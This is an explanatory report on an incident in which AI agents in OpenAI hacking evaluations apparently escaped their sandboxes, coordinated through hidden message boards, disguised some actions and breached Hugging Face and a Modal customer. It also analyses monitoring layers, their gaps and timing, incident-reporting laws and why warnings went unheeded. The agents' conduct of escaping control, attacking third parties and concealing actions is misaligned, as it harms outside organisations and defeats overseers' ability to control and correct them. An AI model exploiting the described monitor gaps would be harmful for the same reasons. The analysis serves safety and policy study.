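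### OpenAI's thirty-minute rules

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the time limits OpenAI set after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any time of day or night. If they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

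These rules covered all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) and all evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They also covered every use of Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

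The most important change under the August rule is that an alert of the highest severity leads to a pause if staff are still unsure about it, so responders have to justify continuing rather than stopping.

However, the rule might not have stopped the run that staff let continue on 27 June. It applies only to the most severe alerts, and someone might have ranked a port sweep lower. It also depends on what "false positive" means. The port sweep was real, but a responder who thought port sweeps were normal in a hacking evaluation could have called the alert a false positive. OpenAI could fix this by defining a false positive as an alert about something that did not happen, and treating permitted behaviour as a separate category that needs evidence of permission.

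A rule that requires a pause also makes false alerts more disruptive. At the 45% precision in the invented example, more than half of pauses would be unnecessary. OpenAI can therefore give the highest severity to only a few kinds of behaviour, and an alert just below that level does not trigger the pause rule. In late August, OpenAI was still developing the severity levels. It planned similar thresholds for misbehaviour in training, to decide whether to contain it immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next run.

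OpenAI still relies on people to carry out the pause. It was building software to end an evaluation if nobody responded to a page within a short time, and it says its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

### Changes in October, and other companies

On 29 October, OpenAI published a fuller account of its monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers that come before a human responds: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The probes are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity.

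NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI has set the probes to flag too much because the reviewer and the investigative agent can dismiss false alarms later. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of unflagged activity to find out what the probes miss. In the invented example, where the monitor misses one dangerous run a day, a 5% sample would include a missed run only about once every 20 days, and the reviewer would read a million harmless runs in that time.

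The most sensitive activity, such as training runs for the most capable models, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

Even then, a serious violation could continue for up to 90 minutes with the staff following the rules: 30 minutes until the next check, 30 until the alert and 30 for the staff to decide. On 11 July, agents got secrets out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and had posted working credentials to their message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. Ninety minutes may be soon enough to stop agents that are still exploring, but it is too long once they have found a way in.

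The human response to alerts also has gaps. Diario TI reports that OpenAI pages responders around the clock only for alerts from the training of its most capable models. Other alerts reach them only during working hours, so one raised on a Friday evening could wait until Monday. For internal Codex traffic, OpenAI has switched alerts off.

Anthropic relied more on review after the event. According to Diario TI, the company's August Risk Report, with data up to 15 July, describes automated monitors that check transcripts of internal use afterwards, using weaker models than the ones being monitored. Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, including the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models broke into real companies. A breach confined to one run had a 1 in 500 chance of being in that sample, so the alert threshold hardly mattered. For actions that do their damage in seconds,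 a blocking classifier like the one Anthropic has since added to its evaluations is better than paging someone, provided it rarely blocks legitimate work.

Google DeepMind has also described a layered system for its internal agents. All three companies rely heavily on reading the models' written reasoning, which they consider fragile evidence, according to Diario TI.

### Would the current monitor have caught the breach?

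In August, OpenAI said its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It gave more precise figures in October. In a replay of the recorded activity with the expanded system, the alert went off about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

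If this alert came thirty hours before the agents first got secrets out of a Hugging Face server, the technical report's timeline would date it to 22:38 on 9 July. This time fits an escape that night, in which an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then got past the network block. The comparison below assumes that the replay's alert came at about that time.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Before the assumed alert |
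|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access | 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| Agents set up a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 31 hours |
| Agents run code in a workload belonging to a Modal customer | 9 July, 08:30 | 14 hours |

If OpenAI dates the breach from the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server, at 16:07 on 11 July, the alert may have come several hours later still. The system would probably have given OpenAI time to protect Hugging Face, but not the Modal customer, whose software the agents had already entered.

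OpenAI ran the replay itself on a case it already knew in detail, so the test was easy to pass. The company does not say whether the monitor in the August claim included the improvements OpenAI made with hindsight.

The August documents also make the claim without giving a false-alarm rate. Suppose that 30,000 agents took part in the evaluations between 8 and 13 July, which is consistent with the "tens of thousands" that OpenAI reportedly launched. If the monitor had raised a false alarm for 0.1% of them, the security team would have received about 5 false pages a day and could easily have investigated each one. At 1%, it would have received 50 a day. Investigating each for half an hour would have taken 25 staff hours a day, and the team would have had to pick out the page that mattered from many false ones.

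To judge the claim, an outsider would need the following figures, all measured at the threshold used in the replay:

- how often the monitor pages staff about hacking evaluations in which the agents stay within bounds, since these are harder to tell apart from a real escape than ordinary coding is
- how many pages it sends each day across everything it monitors
- what share of those pages turn out to be real
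- how many incidents it catches, and how quickly, among those that its developers did not use to improve it

OpenAI is well placed to produce these figures because it has the records of millions of runs. Its October post also covers simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Simulated attacks can test the monitor on behaviour it was not designed to detect, and audits can reveal false alarms and misses.

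A case from September is better evidence than the replay. During a training run, a model exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and got online. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. Nobody had specified what the monitor should look for in that run, and the response was much faster than the rules require. But this is a single success, reported by OpenAI, and an escape that the monitor missed would not have produced an alert to report.

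## Thresholds for reporting to authorities

When a monitor at OpenAI raises an alert, only OpenAI's staff receive it. A government learns of the event if the company volunteers the information or is legally required to report it. Laws on advanced AI require few reports, because nearly all their reporting duties apply only after harm has occurred.

### Duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 73, requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

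The National Law Review reported in July that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, had postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Their start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Until the rules apply, Article 73 has little practical effect.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus left it in place. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

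The deadlines in days come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the two shortest limits as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

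The code also requires signatories to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that this is because information that points to a coming incident is often scattered, and systems may have overwritten it by the time the company learns of the incident. A signatory should therefore keep records of events like the port sweep of 27 June, but need not send them to anyone unless a serious incident follows.

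California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
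- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through the model's help with weapons of mass destruction, its cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or its escape from control
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour

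The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but sets a much shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. In California, the period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument.

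| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of the four results in Article 3(49) | The same results; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
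| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority |
| Near misses | No duty | No duty to report | No general duty, but the deception category requires no harm | Same as California |
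| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Same | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| In effect | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### The breach under each definition

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local.

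This is clearly right for most of the definition. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but a loss of control counts under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control, which matches two of the routes to catastrophic harm, but nothing suggests the damage came anywhere near $1 billion.

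The deception category is harder to rule out because it requires no injury or damage. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had disguised their actions, though only on a small scale. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not the deception of OpenAI. (Mission Local describes the law as covering only events outside an evaluation, but the exception appears only in this category.) The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law does not explain how to judge this, and reasonable officials could disagree.

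Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he could not have relied on their published findings about disguised actions. In a statement for Mission Local's September article, his office correctly said that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents, but it didn't answer the question about deception.

The RAISE Act would have produced the same result if it had been in force, because it uses the same words. An earlier version would probably have covered the breach. Its definition of a "safety incident", as described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the breach. It brought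 key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The relevant reporting threshold in the EU code is a "serious cybersecurity breach", which requires neither injury nor a minimum sum of damage. The agents' access to Hugging Face's production servers and private code seems serious enough to meet it. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities.

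OpenAI may have notified the authorities as a precaution, so the notification does not prove that it had a legal duty to do so. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, but the main driver of the breach was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Article 73 would not have applied even if it had been in force, because attacking test software is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

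The deadlines also depend on when the reporting period starts. The table below gives two hypothetical starting points: 27 June, when responders traced the port sweep to ExploitGym, and 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Time limit | Report due if the clock starts on 27 June | Report due if the clock starts on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 30 June | 23 July |
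| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 2 July | 25 July |
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 4 August |

Every date in the last column falls after the attack ended and after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. With a duty to report near misses, New York's deadline could have fallen at the end of June, 11 days before agents first got into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen a day after they got in. To give early warning, a law therefore needs both a lower reporting threshold and a short deadline.

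Even a report on 30 June might have achieved nothing. OpenAI's responders knew far more about the port sweep than a state official would have learned from a short report, and they let the run continue.

### Why legislators chose harm

Harms such as a death or a destroyed power station are easy to recognise, so a company can't plausibly claim it was unsure whether to report them. Harm-based triggers also keep the number of reports low enough for a small office to read them all.

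In *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research proposes a definition of AI incidents that threaten national security. It warns that a narrow definition misses attacks, while a wide one creates unnecessary work. Staff also take longer to decide whether an event qualifies if the definition is complicated. Apollo Research wants developers to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, which is practical only if they can classify it quickly.

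Roughly 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts in OpenAI's internal monitoring over five months. If the reporting threshold were so low that the company had to report each of them, an agency would receive about 200 reports a month from this source alone.

While amending SB 53 during its passage, California legislators narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

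However, SB 53 also says that timely reporting should help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge in frontier models. The Hugging Face breach was strong evidence of such a capability, yet officials concluded that the law did not require a report. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the takeover of a German wiki. If so, the state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents could leave out the most important events of 2026.

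The law has one other channel that could provide earlier information. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer could describe near misses in these summaries, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. A quarterly summary would also usually arrive too late to stop an attack that develops over two weeks.

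*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 a critical first step but argues that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. Wiener has an obvious interest in defending that bill, which would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down.

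### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI's policy brief of 18 September recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Reporting rules would need both changes to cover the warnings at OpenAI, because the early events did no serious harm and every agent involved was in training or evaluation.

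The brief also calls for:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent
- rules on which data developers must preserve
- a trial of "safe harbour" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly
- plans from developers to fix failures, with checks that they do so and a way to share the lessons across the industry

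An independent investigation would probably add the most. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach agreed with OpenAI not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded. A public investigator with the power to demand documents could obtain the ticket from 27 June and question the staff who wrote it. The EU's rules would not have closed this gap because, as GovAI points out, they do not require an independent investigation either.

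Such investigations are expensive. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used roughly $400,000 worth of AI models and covered only 18 days of events. No government could do this for every near miss, so the scheme depends on how it defines "sufficiently serious". Reporting should be cheaper, because a well-run company will already have a record of the event.

A harder objection is that a candid report can become evidence against the company that files it. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, but its Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies, the legislature or the federal government. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, so a company that discloses a breach has good reason to expect legal trouble.

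The penalties for not reporting are small by comparison. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first violation and $3 million for each later one, and California's maximum is $1 million. In a doubtful case, a company with billions in revenue might risk such a fine rather than file a report that its opponents could use as an admission of fault.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends a safe harbour that protects companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. This is better than immunity for the event itself, which would let a company escape a victim's claim by reporting the event. Regulators could promise not to use a near-miss report as evidence to justify a fine, while Hugging Face would remain free to sue over the breach.

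Sending near misses through a separate channel can also keep the number of reports manageable. In US aviation, pilots have long sent confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers both voluntary channels and mandatory thresholds.

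AI companies could report minor near misses in a monthly batch, and report immediately if an agent gains unauthorised access to a network or tries to reach an outside system. The port sweep of 27 June would have required an immediate report, while an agent's note in a software repository could have waited for the batch.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have been useful in July, when the evaluations ran without chain-of-thought monitors. But a duty to monitor does not by itself require developers to report what they find, and staff can still dismiss an alert if nobody outside the company will learn of it.

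### Voluntary notice to US agencies

At the federal level, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes closest to what GovAI wants. It covers near misses as well as incidents in training and evaluation, and one of its ten practices is "Notify Government". Other practices include coordinating with affected parties, sharing information publicly and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the operator.

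Because the guidance is voluntary, a company that keeps quiet breaks no law. The agencies also advise each company to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. Two companies could therefore see the same port sweep and reach opposite conclusions about whether it deserves a call to Washington. (The guidance also covers when to restart agents after an incident.)

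Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September. The bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA. As of 21 October, it was before the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The bill's deadline is as short as New York's, but a failed escape at one of these suppliers would have to be reported only if it counted as a security incident with an acute national security risk. Few near misses would meet that test.

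### Material incidents in securities filings

Companies whose shares trade on US markets have a separate duty to inform investors, which depends on whether the information is material. Under a standard the US Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has generally required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material.

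*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC build on this rule by defining material AI incidents. Its examples include systematic model failures, major service outages, errors that require widespread remedies for customers, and the loss of an essential model from an outside supplier.

Filings have the advantage of being public, unlike the reports to California and New York. But materiality measures how much an event matters to the filing company's investors, and an agent may harm people who aren't investors. If a listed company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had supplied the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, the deletion would hardly have mattered to its investors.

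Near misses are even less likely to qualify because they usually cost the company almost nothing. The SEC's rule also did not apply to OpenAI in July because its shares were not publicly traded.

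## Why recorded warnings go unread

No law required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May and June 2026, so those warnings could help only if somebody inside the company used them. Critics have argued since August that nobody did. The argument is easier to test with its premises written out:

1. A person or a program recorded a warning before the harm.
2. Someone with authority to stop or postpone the activity could have found the record with reasonable effort.
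3. Reading it would have changed that person's decision, and the new decision would have prevented or reduced the harm.

If all three hold, the failure to consult the record contributed to the harm. It need not have been the only cause. The breach of Hugging Face also depended on unknown flaws in Artifactory, reduced safeguards and tasks that the agents could not solve. (By OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved.)

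### The premises at OpenAI

| Warning (2026) | Recorded? | Could someone with authority have found it? | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' notes in Artifactory, from 12 May | Yes, by the agents themselves | Only by looking through the repository | None known |
| A team's observation, late May | Unclear; OpenAI says only that the team saw it | Probably, by asking that team | None known |
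| Port sweep, 27 June | Yes | Yes, and on-call staff investigated it | The run continued |
| Two employees' emails, months before the breach | Yes | Yes, and executives answered them | The tests continued |

The argument is strongest for the restart of the evaluations on 7 July. The alert of 27 June was on file, the staff who had investigated it worked for the same company, and the evaluations had already stopped, so asking around would have taken little extra time. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board.

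It is much less certain that knowing about the board would have changed the leaders' decision. The responders of 27 June knew about it and still advised that the run could continue, so the leaders might have restarted the evaluations anyway. OpenAI did act forcefully on 20 July. In the first hours of that day, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym entirely and removed Artifactory from the research environment. But since 7 July, its agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure and had probably broken into another company, though OpenAI learned of the probable break-in only later that day.

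It is easier to show that removing Artifactory sooner would have helped. Agents got back onto the internet through it on 8 July and set up their new board there, so removing it a day earlier would have taken away both that route and the board. They might have found another way out, but each agent would have had to look for it alone.

An unread warning can matter even if the breach would probably have happened anyway. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that leaders who knew about the board would have had a 40% chance of postponing the restart, and that postponing it would have had a 75% chance of preventing the breach. Knowing about the board would then have given OpenAI a 30% chance of avoiding the breach.

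Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents could provide better evidence on much of what is still guesswork.

### Missed, misjudged or overruled

Sabin writes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a warning and failing to act on it are different failures. As far as anyone knows, nobody told the leaders of the July response about the board, so they never read the warning. On 27 June, however, responders read the alert, traced it to the right evaluation and decided that the run could go on, so a rule requiring staff to read every alert would have changed nothing that day.

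The 27 June decision may still involve an unread warning, because the responders may not have known what another team saw in late May.

The executives who received the two employees' emails also saw the warning, but they answered that the tests had to move quickly. They chose to accept the risk, and better record-keeping would not have prevented that.

The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board may be another case. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks that agents were targeting the site. But Nolan wrote this on 7 September, so they may have known only since August, after the breach.

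Researchers in medicine, computer security and spaceflight have studied why organisations fail to use warnings they already have. Their explanations make different predictions, so the evidence from OpenAI supports some better than others.

### Too many alerts

People who receive many false alerts come to expect the next one to be false too. This is called alert fatigue. Hospitals have the best data on it, because prescribing software logs both the alert and what the doctor did next.

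*Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care* (Weingart et al., 2003) examined 3,481 consecutive alerts at five practices. Doctors overrode 91% of the allergy alerts and 89% of those about severe drug interactions. Few patients came to harm. In a sample of 189 alerts, the researchers found three harmful drug reactions after overrides and none where the doctor had heeded the alert, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reviewers considered more than a third of the alerts inappropriate.

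In a larger study, *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues analysed 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 53% of them, and reviewers who examined a sample of those overrides judged only about half appropriate. A high override rate therefore includes both sensible and bad decisions, and someone has to read the cases to tell them apart.

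Clinicians seem to ignore alerts more because many arrive at once and repeat old information than because they gradually become numb to them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. But clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over the following months.

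Security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's networks for attacks, have a similar problem. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title reflects how practitioners talk about their alarms and is not a measured rate. Many of the alarms that practitioners called false had correctly detected something, but legitimate activity had caused it. The researchers call these benign triggers. Analysts learn to recognise them from experience with the organisation, and much of that knowledge is never written down.

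The response to the 27 June alert looks more like staff mistaking it for a benign trigger than like alert fatigue. The staff on call traced the alert to a particular evaluation and found out how the agents were using Artifactory. If they had been suffering from alert fatigue, they would most likely have closed it without looking into it. A port sweep from a hacking test has an obvious innocent explanation, so once staff had found the test, they may have felt they had explained the alert.

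Fatigue could still have affected how long they spent on the question. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many alerts the same people handled that day and how many earlier port sweeps had come from permitted tests. OpenAI has published neither figure, so alert fatigue, the best-documented explanation in other fields, remains one of the least documented at the company.

### Records split between teams

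Each team may hold evidence that looks minor on its own. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that this happened with the Hugging Face breach. A researcher reading a transcript can see odd behaviour by a model, a security tool can flag suspicious use of a credential, and the person who runs the servers may notice only that a service is failing. Each observation suggests a different response, such as adjusting the task, revoking the credential or restarting the server.

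Singh adds that hiring more reviewers does not solve this by itself. A reviewer can understand everything that happened in one agent's task and still miss that a discovery there changed what agents did in other tasks.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the same difficulty in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of the intelligence available before the Japanese attack of December 1941. American officials received decoded diplomatic messages, intercepted radio traffic, and reports from the ambassador in Tokyo, but no single person or agency had all of these signals at once.

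At OpenAI, the late-May observation is the best evidence for this explanation, because it apparently never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. A message from that team to the security staff would count against the explanation, because the information would then have crossed the boundary and been lost later.

A boundary between departments is a weaker explanation for the eight days between 27 June and 5 July, since incident responders handled both events. They may have been different people on different shifts, but they presumably had access to the same tickets, so something else probably kept the June findings from the leaders in July.

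### Behaviour that fits no category

Staff who receive a report usually classify it by type of problem, which determines who handles it and how fast. A report that fits no category may not be assigned to anyone.

The agents' first notes in Artifactory, for example, required no break-in, so a security analyst looking for one would have found nothing. Messages between agents were not suspicious in themselves either, because OpenAI allows its agents to communicate on some tasks through a dedicated tool. A researcher who saw a few messages might have assumed that these agents had permission. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can take the combined expertise of its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams.

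This explains why the notes were neglected, but not why other warning signs the team saw in late May were too. Some of the agents were getting onto the internet without permission. That and port sweeps have been ordinary categories of security problem for decades. If OpenAI's old reporting forms had a box for either, the lack of a suitable category cannot be the main reason the warnings had so little effect.

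### Fixing the fault and closing the case

Fixing a visible problem removes the reason to ask what caused it. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. When something went wrong, such as missing linen or equipment, the nurses nearly always dealt with the immediate problem, perhaps by borrowing from another ward, but in more than nine out of ten cases they did nothing about the cause. In those cases, the people who could have fixed the supply never heard that it had failed.

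OpenAI's engineers did far more in July than find a quick workaround, but their repairs addressed only how the agents had got in. They did not address why agents in separate runs had been working together, or whether the models would try again. Singh warns that a repaired service can look like a return to normal and become reason enough to carry on.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 on 6 July and had refused three attempts to reach outside addresses through it by 12:56 that day. OpenAI does not say who or what made those attempts, or whether anyone noticed them at the time. Someone checking only the repair would have seen the refusals as good news, because the new restrictions had held. But if agents made the attempts, the refusals were also evidence that the agents were still trying to get out.

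This explanation would be weaker if the restart paperwork discussed the agents' behaviour at all, because that would mean the leaders had looked beyond the software fault and knowingly accepted the remaining risk.

### Growing used to deviations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It describes how a group comes to accept departures from what it originally considered safe because nothing terrible happens when it does.

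The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint. Engineers had first found heat damage to a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although under their design the rings should not have been damaged.

Vaughan reviewed more than 100,000 pages of NASA's documents and transcripts of official interviews, and found a repeated sequence. Engineers saw a sign of danger and formally acknowledged that the risk had risen. They then analysed the evidence and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew. The successful flight became part of the evidence that the next instance of damage was acceptable too. On Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following the rules, and the signals looked weak, ambiguous or routine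 at the time.

Singh applies this lesson to OpenAI, and some of the evidence fits. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by unintended means, a common problem in training and evaluation. It adds that users may want an agent to find shortcuts, so reward hacking is hard to distinguish from useful behavior. The employee who spoke to TIME said models had also escaped from sandboxes before. Staff who had seen many agents cheat or escape without lasting damage might well have seen the message board as another such case.

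But normalisation requires a history of acceptance, and nobody has documented one at OpenAI. The most direct evidence would be tickets showing that staff once stopped runs for behaviour like this and later let such runs continue. The only clear decision of this kind that is publicly known is the one made on 27 June.

Normalisation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that records were split between teams. NASA's engineers knew the history of the rings well and had got used to it. If OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board, they could not have got used to it. They could have got used to agents misbehaving in general, but that claim is vaguer and harder to test.

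### No step that requires a search

People rarely look for old records without a reason, and a restart after a repair gives them little reason to look. If the procedure only requires them to confirm that the fault is fixed, they can complete it without seeing a warning in last week's tickets.

Hospitals can collect incident reports and still make little use of them. For *Adverse-event-reporting practices by US hospitals* (2008), Farley, Haviland and colleagues surveyed risk managers at a national sample of hospitals, and 1,652 responded (81%). Virtually all of the hospitals had a central system for reporting harmful events, but only about a fifth fully distributed summaries of the reports and considered what was in them. The risk managers were describing their own hospitals, so the true share may be lower.

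OpenAI's leaders did not know about the board, which suggests that staff did not search thoroughly before the restart. The tickets from 27 June would have mentioned the board if staff wrote down what they had found. OpenAI has published no restart procedure from before the breach, so one may have required a search that staff skipped or did badly.

Requiring people to search past incidents does not guarantee that they will act on the warnings they find. NASA held formal reviews before every flight, and the condition of the booster joints came up repeatedly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. They pointed to joint damage on an earlier cold flight, but a warm flight had also had damage, so temperature did not seem decisive.

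Before the Challenger launch, NASA and its contractor met to discuss the danger that cold posed to the booster's O-rings, but they did not compare the flights with ring damage to all the flights without it. The presidential commission made that comparison after the accident and found heat damage to the rings on 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, and on every colder launch. NASA and its contractor already had these records, which would have settled the argument.

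### Pressure to continue

A warning that threatens a deadline gives its readers a motive to play it down. The emails Frenkel and colleagues describe are the best evidence that this happened at OpenAI, because the reporters saw the messages themselves. Two employees also told the reporters that for months staff had raised concerns about testing. Some had asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. Each time, the employees said, the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

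OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes all such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. The employees are anonymous, and they may remember the concerns that managers did not act on better than the ones they addressed. Still, the executives' answer about releasing the models on time is unusually direct evidence of a motive.

The same article describes warnings from outside researchers that OpenAI initially disregarded, but deadlines don't seem to explain every case. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, which studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. His report made no progress in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, who all responded. The delay looks more like a failure to get the report to the right people than a decision to put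 the schedule first.

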